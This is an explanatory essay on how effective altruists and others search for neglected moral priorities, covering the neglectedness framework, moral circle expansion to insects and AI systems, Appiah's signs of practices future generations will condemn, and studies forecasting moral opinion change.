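# How to find neglected priorities before they are recognised: the heuristics and their record

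## What an unrecognised priority is and how people search for one

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to decide which ones should get people's money and careers. A cause is a problem area such as malaria, factory farming or the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Most of the work compares causes that people already know about. A smaller part involves looking for causes that almost nobody has noticed, and the people who do this rely on a handful of heuristics, or rules of thumb that suggest where to look. These heuristics yield candidates, which are possible causes that nobody has yet properly assessed and that may turn out to be worth nothing.

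Two overlapping communities use these heuristics most openly. Effective altruism is a movement that took shape in the 2000s. Its members try to work out from evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and direct their donations and careers accordingly. They have concentrated on global health, farmed animals and threats to humanity's survival. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder close to the movement, has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014. The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong, a forum for improving human reasoning and decision-making that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. One of the community's main interests is the danger a superintelligent AI would pose to human survival.

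### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Donors tend to pick a cause because it is familiar, touches them or was in the news, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025). Effective altruists instead compare causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how few resources it receives from donors, businesses and governments relative to its size. Tractability is how much progress more money or work could bring. Open Philanthropy created the framework, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at Oxford, according to *A framework for comparing global problems*.

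Lead poisoning is one example. Coefficient Giving estimates that it kills over 1.5 million people a year. Until 2024, philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it, while malaria and tuberculosis, whose health burdens are similar, received a hundred times more. There were also ways to reduce exposure. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

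80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* treats the three factors as roughly multiplicative, so a newcomer's effort achieves about ten times as much on a problem that is ten times more neglected, all else being equal. This is because returns diminish as people take the easy opportunities first. If progress grows with the logarithm of the total resources R, which 80,000 Hours thinks is the most plausible shape, then the progress from one more dollar is proportional to 1/R. By that rule, a dollar spent on lead before 2024 produced about a hundred times as much progress as a dollar spent on malaria, assuming the two problems were equally tractable, which is a big assumption.

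The rule is least reliable for the most neglected problems, which is where people looking for new causes most want to use it. As R approaches zero, 1/R grows without limit, so a problem that nobody works on would look infinitely attractive. 80,000 Hours concedes that returns can increase while an issue is still extremely small, with fewer than about a hundred people working on it. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum, argues more broadly that the movement gives neglectedness too much weight, when even a shallow look at the problem itself would tell people more. Coefficient Giving has moved some way in this direction. It now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because a problem that looks hopeless in year two may look different in year five.

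### Why a serious problem can go unnoticed

Markets and governments respond to people who can pay, vote or complain. Animals and people not yet born can do none of these things, so 80,000 Hours expects the most neglected problems to involve such groups. Even among living people, individuals shown on the news get more sympathy. When a child known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public gave over $700,000. Malaria kills enough children every day to fill a jumbo jet, but their deaths are rarely reported.

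Future problems are also easy to neglect because people seldom prepare for a kind of disaster they have never seen. For example, they buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake. People also want to avoid embarrassment and look good in front of their peers, so they favour issues that are already popular and may not listen to an argument that sounds absurd, however good it is.

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (Linch, 2019) sets out the philosopher Evan Williams's argument that every society almost certainly misses some serious moral problem. He argues partly from history, since nearly every major society has done terrible things while sincerely believing itself to be good. He also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. It can be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, which wrongs to fix first, whose job it is to fix them, and the far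 future. If there were fifteen such issues and we had a 95% chance of being right on each, the chance of being right on all of them would be 0.95^15, or about 46%. Linch notes that this assumes the issues are independent. If mistakes tend to come together, the chance of being right on all of them is higher than 46%, though 95% confidence on each issue is generous to begin with. The argument does not show where the mistakes are.

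### Cause X and the rules for finding it

In *Moral Progress and Cause X*, a talk at a 2016 effective altruism conference, the philosopher William MacAskill gave the name "Cause X" to one of the most important moral problems of our time that we have not yet clearly conceptualised. He said it might sound laughable today, as animal welfare or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) would have sounded 200 years ago. He also allowed that it might be a problem people know about but have set aside for bad reasons.

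MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who spent his life thinking about ethics. MacAskill said it never occurred to Aristotle that keeping slaves might be wrong, but in the *Politics* Aristotle argues against people who held that slavery was contrary to nature. The example therefore better fits the second kind of Cause X, a wrong that people had heard of and explained away.

People have since used the term differently. The EA Forum's reference entry reserves it for a cause more important than any that effective altruists now prioritise, and warns that there is no definite way to tell whether anyone has found one. *Cause X Guide*, a reading list on the same forum, applies the term to any neglected cause that might match the established ones, and gives fifteen examples, including climate change and mental health. One reader replied that only two of the fifteen, invertebrates and widening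 the moral circle, would count on MacAskill's meaning, because the others already had people working on them full-time or would not sound crazy to the average person.

In late 2016, Kerry Vaughan's *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X* drew three search rules from causes that had once seemed silly.

Vaughan first suggests widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people think count morally. In classical Athens, women had no legal personhood and fathers could discard unwanted infants. Over the centuries the circle has expanded to include slaves, women, foreigners and, partly, animals. Vaughan proposes extending it further, for example to wild animals, insects (he cites an estimate of a billion for every living human) and digital minds, which are computer systems that might have experiences or interests.

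He also recommends looking for coming technological advances that could have large consequences for sentient life. His example of a success is work on the safety of advanced AI. Technologies that aren't threats can qualify too, because the neglected task might be to speed one up, as with growing animal products from cells, or to steer one, as with atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building large objects from very small parts.

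The remaining rule is to look for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which are arguments or facts that would justify a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment. Vaughan's example is that the total value of the future may vastly exceed that of the present, and that people alive now may be able to affect it. Anyone who accepts both premises has reason to rearrange most of their priorities.

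Readers who commented on the forum copy of *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X* objected that Vaughan had derived his heuristics only from successes. One of them also asked how finding a crucial consideration differs from finding a big new cause.

There was an earlier disagreement about the moral circle. At the start of the same year Michelle Hutchinson (2016), in *Finding more effective causes*, had doubted that widening it would turn up much more, because people alive now, animals and future people seemed between them to exhaust the possible beneficiaries. She preferred to look for overlooked groups inside the circle, such as wild animals or people prone to depression, and for new methods of helping, such as breeding animals with a greater disposition to happiness. In a parenthesis she allowed for exceptions, and one of them was self-replicating code. A good deal of later interest went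 to something close to that exception. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, puts the welfare of AI systems on a list of highly neglected areas, together with coups that AI makes possible, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.)

Searchers have other techniques besides Vaughan's three. One, from MacAskill's talk, is to ask what people will condemn when they look back at us in several hundred years. Another is to write a scenario, a step-by-step account of how the future might go, and look for the point where something goes wrong that nobody is preparing for. Searchers can also invert a consensus by supposing that a belief most experts share is false and asking which problems would then become urgent.

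A searcher can also go through a plan, such as one for reaching human-level AI without catastrophe, and mark each necessary step that no person or organisation is responsible for. MacAskill thinks the most valuable work on AI typically comes from people who understood the big picture and saw an important task that almost no one was doing. He gives information security as an example.

The last technique is to look between academic disciplines. Linch's summary of Williams gives a good example of why this might help. Philosophers may say that animals matter if they are conscious, and scientists may say that dolphins are conscious without knowing whether this is important, but society won't learn that dolphins matter until somebody combines the two claims.

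Few people do any of this full-time. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that very few were trying to work out which new areas deserved attention, because most were absorbed in work on the areas they had already chosen.

### Proposing a candidate and testing it

All of these techniques generate candidates without testing them. One commenter complained that Vaughan's list offered nothing like a framework for evaluating the candidates it produced. That is true, but it only matters if nobody evaluates them afterwards.

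Often nobody follows up on a list of proposed priorities. Sempere's *Big List of Cause Candidates* (2020) collected proposals by downloading the EA Forum's posts, 4,077 at the time, searching them for words such as "neglected" and "new cause", and sorting the results by hand. The entries run from nuclear war to painkillers for farm animals to eliminating email. He and a colleague, Ozzie Gooen, thought they might later forecast which candidates would still look promising after much more rigorous research. Just over two years later, his *Interim Update on QURI's Work on EA Cause Area Candidates* (2023) reported that he had abandoned the spreadsheet that rated how promising each candidate was. A researcher had extended the list in 2022, but Sempere did not know whether Charity Entrepreneurship, an obvious user, took any notice of it, and he doubted that Open Philanthropy did. He had come to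 think that getting such a list to organisations that could use it was probably as important as compiling it.

Testing takes far more work. At Coefficient Giving it begins with a shallow investigation, in which staff read background material and interview experts to learn what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who is already working on it. If the cause still looks promising, an investigator writes a full literature review, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes a few exploratory grants. The organisation launches a fund only after this work, and it waits if it cannot find the right person to run it. It has examined hundreds of potential causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms.

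In a forum discussion of Michael Plant's thesis, *Doing good badly*, one contributor argued that people can't really evaluate a whole cause, only particular solutions, so anyone who has not looked hard at the solutions is liable to dismiss the cause too soon. In a case on Sempere's list, Peter Hurford and Marcus Davis estimated that sparing farmed pigs by showing people videos of factory farms costs about $310 per pig-year, with a 90% interval from $46 to $1,100. They compared this with $39 to avert a year of human suffering through malaria charity. The estimate is evidence against the videos, but only weak evidence against farmed animals as a cause, because somebody might find a better method.

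A candidate can have one of four outcomes. It is a hit if later evidence supports it, whether or not anyone ever funded it. Lead exposure is arguably one. A candidate is taken up but unresolved if it has gained dedicated money, staff or institutions, but it is still unclear whether it deserved them. Insect welfare is an example, because organisations study it but whether insects feel anything is not settled. A candidate is a dead end if people pursued it and then dropped it, because its premise failed or because they found nothing useful to do. The fourth outcome is that nobody ever examines the candidate. If Sempere's experience is typical, this may well be the most common outcome.

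It is easy to mistake a funded priority for a correct one, because funding is usually easier to see than correctness. Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what life in jail was like, spread to over 30 states and at least five other countries, and inspired an award-winning documentary. It probably made things worse, because although participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, similar young people who had not taken part improved by more. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent on the programme caused more than $200 of social harm.

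Effective altruists can make the same mistake when they judge their own candidates. *Cause X Guide* picked its fifteen causes by their rank in a survey of the movement, by the endorsement of at least two of its major organisations, or by 50 or more upvotes on its forum, and all three criteria measure popularity. Loss of funding is an equally poor guide to whether a cause was a dead end, since Coefficient Giving may wind down a programme because other donors have crowded into the field.

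## Asking which beings have been left out of moral concern

A search for neglected beings has four steps. The searcher chooses the property that makes a being matter for its own sake, lists every kind of being that might have it, and estimates how many of each kind there are and how likely they are to have the property. Then the searcher finds out who is already acting for them. A group is a candidate if it is huge and has a fair chance of mattering, but almost nobody is acting for it.

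*Moral Circle Explosion*, by the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2022), goes through most of these steps. It reviews eight views about what makes a being matter. Four of them each name a single property: being human, being able to reason, being sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad), or being alive. The other four hold that species and ecosystems matter rather than individuals, that relationships decide who matters, that several properties each bring their own rights, or that ethics does not need a notion of which beings matter.

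Most searchers use sentience as the criterion for moral concern, because requiring reason would exclude many humans and limiting concern to one species looks arbitrary. But the choice of criterion largely determines which beings appear to have been left out. A criterion of life would include plants, which make up an estimated 80% of the planet's biomass. If reasoning were required, chickens would be excluded, but a capable AI system might qualify.

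Sebo accepts that vertebrates are sentient, thinks octopuses probably are, and is very unsure about insects. Some mantids keep mating while another animal eats them, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He gives a low but non-zero probability that plants are sentient, and likewise nematodes, which are microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons. He also asks whether an insect colony, or each of an octopus's several brains, could be a subject in its own right, and admits he has no idea what would follow if they were.

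Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory under which plants feel nothing and 10% confident in one under which they feel something. Sebo thinks that person would be wrong to act as though the first theory were certain. One alternative is to be cautious and treat every being whose sentience is in doubt as fully sentient. Another is to multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were.

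### How a tiny probability can dominate

Multiplying gives strange results when the numbers are large. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) gives rough headcounts of 8 billion humans, over 100 billion domestic animals (mostly chickens and fish) and over a quintillion (10^18) insects and other tiny wild animals. The table below uses those headcounts. Its other numbers, including the number of simple computer programs, are illustrative.

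| Group | Number | Chance of sentience | Capacity for welfare (human = 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 1 | 1 | 8 billion |
| Domestic animals | 10^11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 billion |
| Insects and similar | 10^18 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 billion |
| Simple programs | 10^25 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 1 trillion |

The calculation assumes a 0.1% chance that insects feel anything and a one-in-a-billion chance that the programs do. Even so, insects outweigh humanity by more than twelve to one, and the programs outweigh everything else combined.

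Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of sentience from a one-in-a-trillion chance. With the smaller figure, the programs' product falls to 1 billion and they drop from first place to last. The figures for capacity are just as uncertain. *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?*, a Literary Hub extract from Sebo's later book, points out that ten times as many neurons might mean five or twenty times as much welfare, and that some brains perform more basic operations per second than others. If an insect's capacity is a millionth of a person's instead of a ten-thousandth, the product for insects also falls to 1 billion.

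The gamble also differs from the ones donors usually take. A malaria charity can expect some of its bed nets to save a life and most to make no difference, and over many nets the results average out. But probably either all insects matter morally or none do. On the table's figures, a donor who pays to help them has a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing and a 0.1% chance of achieving an enormous amount, however many insects the money is spread over.

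The total also depends on how far down the list the searcher goes. In 2022 Sebo wrote of quintillions of beings. When he discussed his book *The Moral Circle* with the Prindle Institute (2025), the interviewer introduced it as a case for septillions, a million times as many.

One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Sebo's chapter allows for this without saying where the line should go, and WellBeing International's review of *The Moral Circle* puts his cut-off at roughly one in a thousand. That would exclude the programs in the table. But it would also give a group with a 1 in 900 chance of being sentient its full weight and a group with a 1 in 1,100 chance none, and nobody can estimate a worm's chance of sentience that precisely. Nor would the cut-off exclude insects, since anyone who is "very unsure" about them presumably puts the chance well above one in a thousand.

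Sebo also suggests giving priority to beings that are more likely to matter, other things being equal, but that condition isn't met when one group is a hundred million times larger than another. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) reviewed *The Moral Circle* and a similar book by Jonathan Birch under the title *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*.

A large product is only an estimate of how much is at stake, though. Somebody still has to find a way to help, and nobody has found one for many of the beings on the list.

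### What the search turned up

Concern for farmed animals is the clearest success of asking this question, although effective altruists were not the first to raise it. Jeremy Bentham argued for the moral consideration of animals in the eighteenth century, and William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery, helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Counting the animals showed the scale of the problem, since farms now hold over 100 billion. Scientists have also become more open to the idea that animals are conscious. Donald Griffin, famous for discovering echolocation in bats, was widely dismissed in the 1980s for even raising the subject of animal awareness. In 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the brain structures that generate consciousness.

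Wild animals are a harder case. There may be a trillion wild birds and mammals, and several philosophers think that illness, hunger and other natural causes bring most of them more suffering than happiness. Anthis and Paez suggest that later generations may think it wrong not to help these animals, as people already help human strangers after an earthquake. Proposals range from providing food and shelter to redesigning the animals themselves. Opponents such as Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka regard wild animals as sovereign communities that people should generally leave alone. Environmentalists who value species and ecosystems for their own sake also object, because reducing suffering might mean disrupting both. A society that extends moral concern to both animals and ecosystems may have to choose between them.

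Sebo reports that humans kill trillions of insects a year on insect farms and quadrillions with insecticides, so campaigners could target either practice without trying to manage nature. Octopuses may be a better prospect for campaigners, because the evidence for their sentience is stronger and octopus farming was still growing when Sebo wrote.

Brian Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) applied the question to software. Reinforcement-learning programs try actions, receive numerical rewards and shift towards the actions that earn more, much as the dopamine system in animal brains does. Tomasik reasoned that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs perform simplified versions of operations that matter to an animal's wellbeing, so they deserve a very small but non-zero amount of moral consideration. He guessed that, per learning update, a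 fruit fly with its 100,000 neurons matters thousands of times more than a program, though he said he had made the number up. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes to make one, the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. He gave insects far higher priority for the time being because there are about ten billion billion of them, a figure he had seen in dozens of places without finding the original calculation. He expected the programs to become a pressing issue as computers improved.

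Ten years later AI companies had begun to discuss the question. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic by around 2035. Its argument from consciousness has a moral premise, that consciousness is enough for a being to matter, and a factual one, that certain computations are enough for consciousness and will soon exist in AI systems. The report asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for how to treat them. For most of the previous decade companies had apparently done little or none of this. By autumn 2024 Kyle Fish, a co-author of the report, had joined Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Sam Bowman, who led safety research there, had argued in a personal capacity for laying the groundwork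 for commitments on AI welfare, and Google was advertising for a scientist to study machine consciousness among other topics. AI welfare has therefore gained some staff and attention, but the factual premise is as uncertain as before. Interviewed for Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters* (2026), Sebo still rested the core of his case on our inability to rule out sentience.

### Candidates that stayed speculative

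Tomasik's reasoning about programs has no obvious stopping point. He describes a program that checks a variable called "mood" and chooses "smile" if the value is "happy" and "cry" if it is "sad". The program reflects on its own state in a crude way, but he would not call it appreciably conscious. He also describes a robot with three sensors that broadcasts its most unusual reading to the rest of its software. This robot roughly fits global-workspace theory, which holds that consciousness is the broadcasting of selected information across the brain, and Tomasik thinks it is marginally sentient.

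Even someone who agrees with Tomasik would not know how to make a program that learns from rewards better off. For example, a program learning to balance a pole might receive a reward of 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, so its only feedback seems to be punishment. If a constant c is added to every reward, the total over a fixed run of T steps changes from Σr to Tc + Σr. Every course of action gains the same amount, so the program behaves the same way, but if c is large enough, all its rewards are now positive. It would be absurd if this had turned suffering into happiness. Tomasik considers other distinctions, such as whether the program is seeking something or avoiding something, but a program that seeks a balanced pole is also avoiding a fallen one. He proposes using fewer such programs and replacing punishments with rewards, though by his own argument the second measure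 might achieve nothing.

Tomasik has also written about whether there could be suffering in fundamental physics. If sentience has no lower threshold, this is hard to rule out completely, and particles are so numerous that they could outweigh every other row in a table like the one above. But there is no obvious way to tell whether a particle is faring well or badly, or to do anything about it. Too little work seems to have been done on either simple programs or particles to count them as dead ends.

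Others proposed widening the moral circle as a cause in itself, whichever group came next. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment* (Anthis, 2018) tentatively ranked improving the quality of future lives above ensuring that there are any. If people one day settle other planets or create sentient programs, their values then could determine how astronomical numbers of beings live. The EA Forum's *Moral circle expansion* entry therefore lists expansion as a possible priority in its own right. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had objected in 2013 that values change anyway as people reflect, and that competition between rival values may be zero-sum.

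### Does the circle keep widening?

Vaughan advised searchers to extend a historical trend that the historian William Lecky described in 1869. Lecky wrote that people's benevolence at first included only the family, then a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that altruism began as help for relatives and that reasoning has since extended it to a wide range of beings.

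Anthis and Paez add that one extension of moral concern may help bring about the next. Bentham and John Stuart Mill supported the abolition of slavery, equality for women, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and moral consideration for animals, all well ahead of their time. Abolition was not simply a by-product of economic change, because the transatlantic slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Britain outlawed its part in 1807. These are good examples, but reformers chosen because later generations agreed with them will inevitably appear to have been ahead of their time.

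*The Narrowing Circle*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, collects cases in which the circle of moral concern has shrunk. Gods once had an important place in it. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, and one legislature made amends to Pan after a messenger reported meeting him on the road and hearing him complain of neglect. The dead have lost standing too. New College, Oxford, was founded in 1379 chiefly so that its members would pray for the founder's soul, and they now say two prayers a year for him. Gwern's other examples include fetuses, whose status has risen and fallen across cultures, and prisoners, since American prisons hold at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement on any given day. He argues that people who see a widening circle count each extension as progress and leave out the exclusions, often because they no longer believe that the excluded beings exist.

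One can answer that no god lost anything when people stopped believing in gods. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, which was a change in factual belief, not a moral advance. This answer covers gods such as Pan but not prisoners, who do exist. It also makes the historical trend less useful for finding neglected beings, because whether insects deserve moral concern depends on whether they feel pain, and a history of changing attitudes can't settle that.

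Surveys show that what people believe about a being's feelings can have little effect on how they treat it. Anthis and Paez cite a poll in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people calling themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5–6% since 1999. When researchers asked people how much moral concern they felt for different beings, family and friends ranked first, followed by other groups of humans, then animals that seem highly sentient, then less sentient animals and plants, and finally villains. That ranking comes from a single point in time, so it can't show whether moral concern is widening or narrowing.

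Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. They think the reported circle is widening in some societies, while the implied circle has clearly narrowed because of factory farming. The narrowing is debatable, because farmed animals had little standing before factory farms existed. The farms may have multiplied the harm without removing any animals from the circle.

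Even a steady trend would only record what people came to believe. To extend it, a searcher has to assume that the earlier changes were improvements and that the same reasons apply to the next group. A trend towards inclusion would equally support including insects, fetuses, rivers and chatbots, so nobody could use it to work out which of them have interests. Gwern also finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress. If we know which view we will hold later, why don't we hold it now? He allows that most people may be slow to change, in which case an attentive person could get ahead of them.

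Defenders of widening the circle reply that their case doesn't depend on the trend. Anthis and Paez argue that all sentient beings matter at least somewhat, because our choices can make their lives go better or worse, and that people currently disregard the interests of many of them. Both premises could be true even if the circle had been shrinking for centuries. This is a good reply, but the searcher still needs evidence about the sentience of each kind of being, and for insects and software that evidence is weak.

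Anthis and Paez also consider the danger of including too much. If a community shares a fixed stock of resources with beings that turn out not to matter morally, it wrongs the members who had a claim to those resources. They answer that people should weigh each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be right, and that wrongful exclusion has historically been far more common than wrongful inclusion. Sebo agrees about the history, and adds that treating someone as a thing is worse than the opposite mistake.

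The historical claim is less secure than it looks, because if the gods do not exist, every sacrifice and temple was a case of wrongful inclusion, and societies spent resources on them for thousands of years. For AI systems, Long and colleagues (Sebo among them) think that dismissing a system that matters morally and caring for one that does not could both do grave harm, the second to humans and other animals, so they do not recommend simply erring on the side of inclusion.

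## Asking what later generations will condemn

If Williams is right that every society almost certainly misses some serious moral problem, ours probably does too. Some people therefore try to guess which of today's practices later generations will look back on with disgust. Unlike a search for overlooked kinds of beings, this can reveal wrongs done to people whose moral standing nobody disputes.

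In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (*Washington Post*, September 2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposes three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation. First, people have already heard the arguments against it, as they had heard the case against slavery for centuries. Second, its defenders offer no moral argument in reply and instead appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, for example by asking how anyone could grow cotton without slaves. Third, its supporters avoid facts that might force them to face their own part in it. People who ate slave-grown sugar didn't think about where it came from, which is why abolitionists published detailed pictures of slave ships.

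### Appiah's four candidates

Appiah named four practices in the article, which The Capital Times reprinted as *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings* (2010). The first was the American prison system. The United States had 4% of the world's population and 25% of its prisoners, and people who defended prison conditions usually talked about costs or administrative difficulties. The second was industrial meat production. Appiah observed that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely offer a moral justification and try not to think about it too much. The third was the isolation of old people. Nearly 2 million Americans lived in nursing homes, and some 14,000 old people died in the French heat wave of 2003 while many families were away on holiday. The fourth was damage to the environment, including overfishing, greenhouse gases and spreading deserts.

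He applied all three signs to prisons and meat, but his passage on old people mentions none of them. That is a gap, because many old people value their independence, which is a moral defence of living apart from their families.

Sixteen years is too short to judge Appiah's predictions, and all four practices continue. The American prison population has fallen since 2010 but is still among the largest in the world. Factory farms still hold nearly all of the country's farmed animals, although effective altruists have made those animals one of their main causes. Governments from nearly every country adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, so official opinion on climate change has moved towards Appiah's view, but global emissions have kept rising. No comparable movement seems to have formed for isolated old people.

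None of the four was a new discovery in 2010, and neither were the candidates that others added. When people guess what the future will condemn, they tend to name what they already condemn themselves. In *What will future generations condemn us for?*, a post on a blog of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, Green (2010) wrote that Appiah's signs oddly leave out the unnecessary infliction of suffering. His additions included the world's tolerance of mass hunger alongside mass obesity, and the lack of global taxes to guarantee everyone a basic income, much as one would expect from an anti-poverty campaigner.

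### Trying the signs on past practices

Appiah warned that not every disputed practice ends up discredited. He wrote that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement will come to look like common sense, as abolition did, or misguided, as Prohibition did (the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933). He also cited the book burners of Boston's Watch and Ward Society and the anti-vice societies that campaigned against claret, contraceptives and sexually candid novels.

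He did not check whether his signs would have distinguished the two sorts of movement. The table is a rough attempt to make that check for practices he mentions. Its entries are judgements that a historian might dispute.

| Practice | Were the arguments against it well known? | Did defenders lack a moral argument? | Did supporters avoid the facts? | Later opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
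| Slavery in the Americas, about 1800 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Condemns it | Caught |
| Denying women the vote, about 1900 | Yes | Partly | No | Condemns it | Unclear |
| Hanging men for homosexuality, about 1800 | No | No | No | Condemns it | Missed |
| Lynching, about 1900 | Yes | No | No | Condemns it | Missed |
| Drinking alcohol, about 1910 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Accepts it | Wrongly flagged |
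| Reading candid novels, about 1900 | Yes | No | No | Accepts it | Rightly ignored |

Slavery fits Appiah's three signs best, as expected, since he used it to illustrate all of them. Even so, its defenders did make moral arguments. The American senator John C. Calhoun, for example, called it "a positive good" in 1837.

Lynching fits Appiah's signs badly, although it is one of the horrors that open his article. Mobs burned people at picnics, so nobody there was avoiding the facts. They also claimed to be punishing crimes, which is a moral argument even if the charges were false. The people who hanged men for homosexuality likewise believed they were upholding God's law.

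Someone who applied the signs to drinking in 1910 would have wrongly expected later generations to condemn it. Temperance campaigners had been making their case for decades, drinkers mostly appealed to custom, and many presumably preferred not to think about the families that drink had ruined. But some defended drinking as a matter of personal liberty, and a searcher who took that defence seriously might have avoided the mistake.

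These cases suggest that the signs work better for practices people continue despite feeling guilty than for practices they defend with conviction. There are only six cases, all hand-picked, so they can't give an error rate.

### Wrongs that nobody has argued against

Appiah's test requires the arguments against a practice to be familiar already, so it cannot uncover a wrong that nobody has noticed, which may be a serious limit. Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress* quotes a blogger at *The Economist* who, in reply to Appiah, suspected that our grandchildren's complaints would surprise most of us. Appiah's signs are better suited to the other sort of Cause X that MacAskill allowed for, a problem that people know about but have set aside for bad reasons.

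The treatment of AI systems shows how hard the signs can be to apply. In 2010 hardly anyone had argued that software might deserve moral concern, so a searcher using the signs would have passed over the issue. Tomasik, Long and others have since made that argument in public, so a searcher could now apply the signs, but the result is unclear. A company can reply that its systems probably feel nothing, which is a relevant answer rather than an appeal to tradition. Developers who don't examine their systems for consciousness might be avoiding an uncomfortable fact, or they might have no reliable way to check.

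### Can anyone predict moral opinion?

In 2019 Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson published a model of opinion change in *Nature Human Behaviour* that gives better evidence on this than the table does. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes how they compared its predictions with over 40 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. Opinions gained ground when people could defend them by appealing to fairness or the avoidance of harm. Opinions that rested on loyalty, authority, purity or religion sometimes gained for a while but lost support over time, among conservatives as well as liberals. Support for same-sex marriage rose quickly because its supporters appealed to fairness and its opponents to authority and purity. On euthanasia both sides have powerful arguments, so opinion moves more slowly.

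The researchers' explanation is that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while conservatives respond about equally to those and to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals would therefore gradually move towards whichever opinion arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support. Conservatives would then meet more people who hold that opinion, hear more arguments for it, and adopt it too. Earlier experiments on which arguments persuade whom had given mixed results, but *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) found support for this explanation with 375 participants and nine issues.

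To turn the idea into forecasts, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ask which ones support an opinion and which support its opposite. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, they take the share of people who chose it for the opinion and subtract the share who chose it for the opposite. The average of these differences is the opinion's argument advantage, which lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is then:

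logit(later share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

Here logit(y) is the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), which keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimate the constants α and β from past trends.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, first tested this on past data. Starting from 2010, they "predicted" American support for 63 opinions in 2018 with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 from extending past trends and 6.7 from assuming no change. People had rated the arguments years after 2010, so this was not a true forecast. They may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a view that has already won.

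The researchers therefore also registered forecasts in advance for 102 opinions, 60 of which appeared in the next national survey, in 2021. The forecasts' typical error was 5.4 points, the same as from extending past trends and barely better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change. They got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out 14 questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol raised this to 76%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The pandemic had also forced the survey online, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent changes may only reflect who replied.

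Results from other countries are stronger. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared argument advantage with changes in opinion on 33 issues across 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. The view that homosexuality can be justified had the largest argument advantage, 0.57, and gained support fastest. The odds of holding it nearly doubled every ten years; at that rate, support would rise from 40% to about 56% in a decade.

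Some predictions clearly failed. Equal rights for legal immigrants had an argument advantage of 0.47 but lost support, perhaps because rising migration made people worry more about its economic and social effects. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the opposite view had the argument advantage. Appiah lists beating children among the practices that people once thought right and we now find horrifying.

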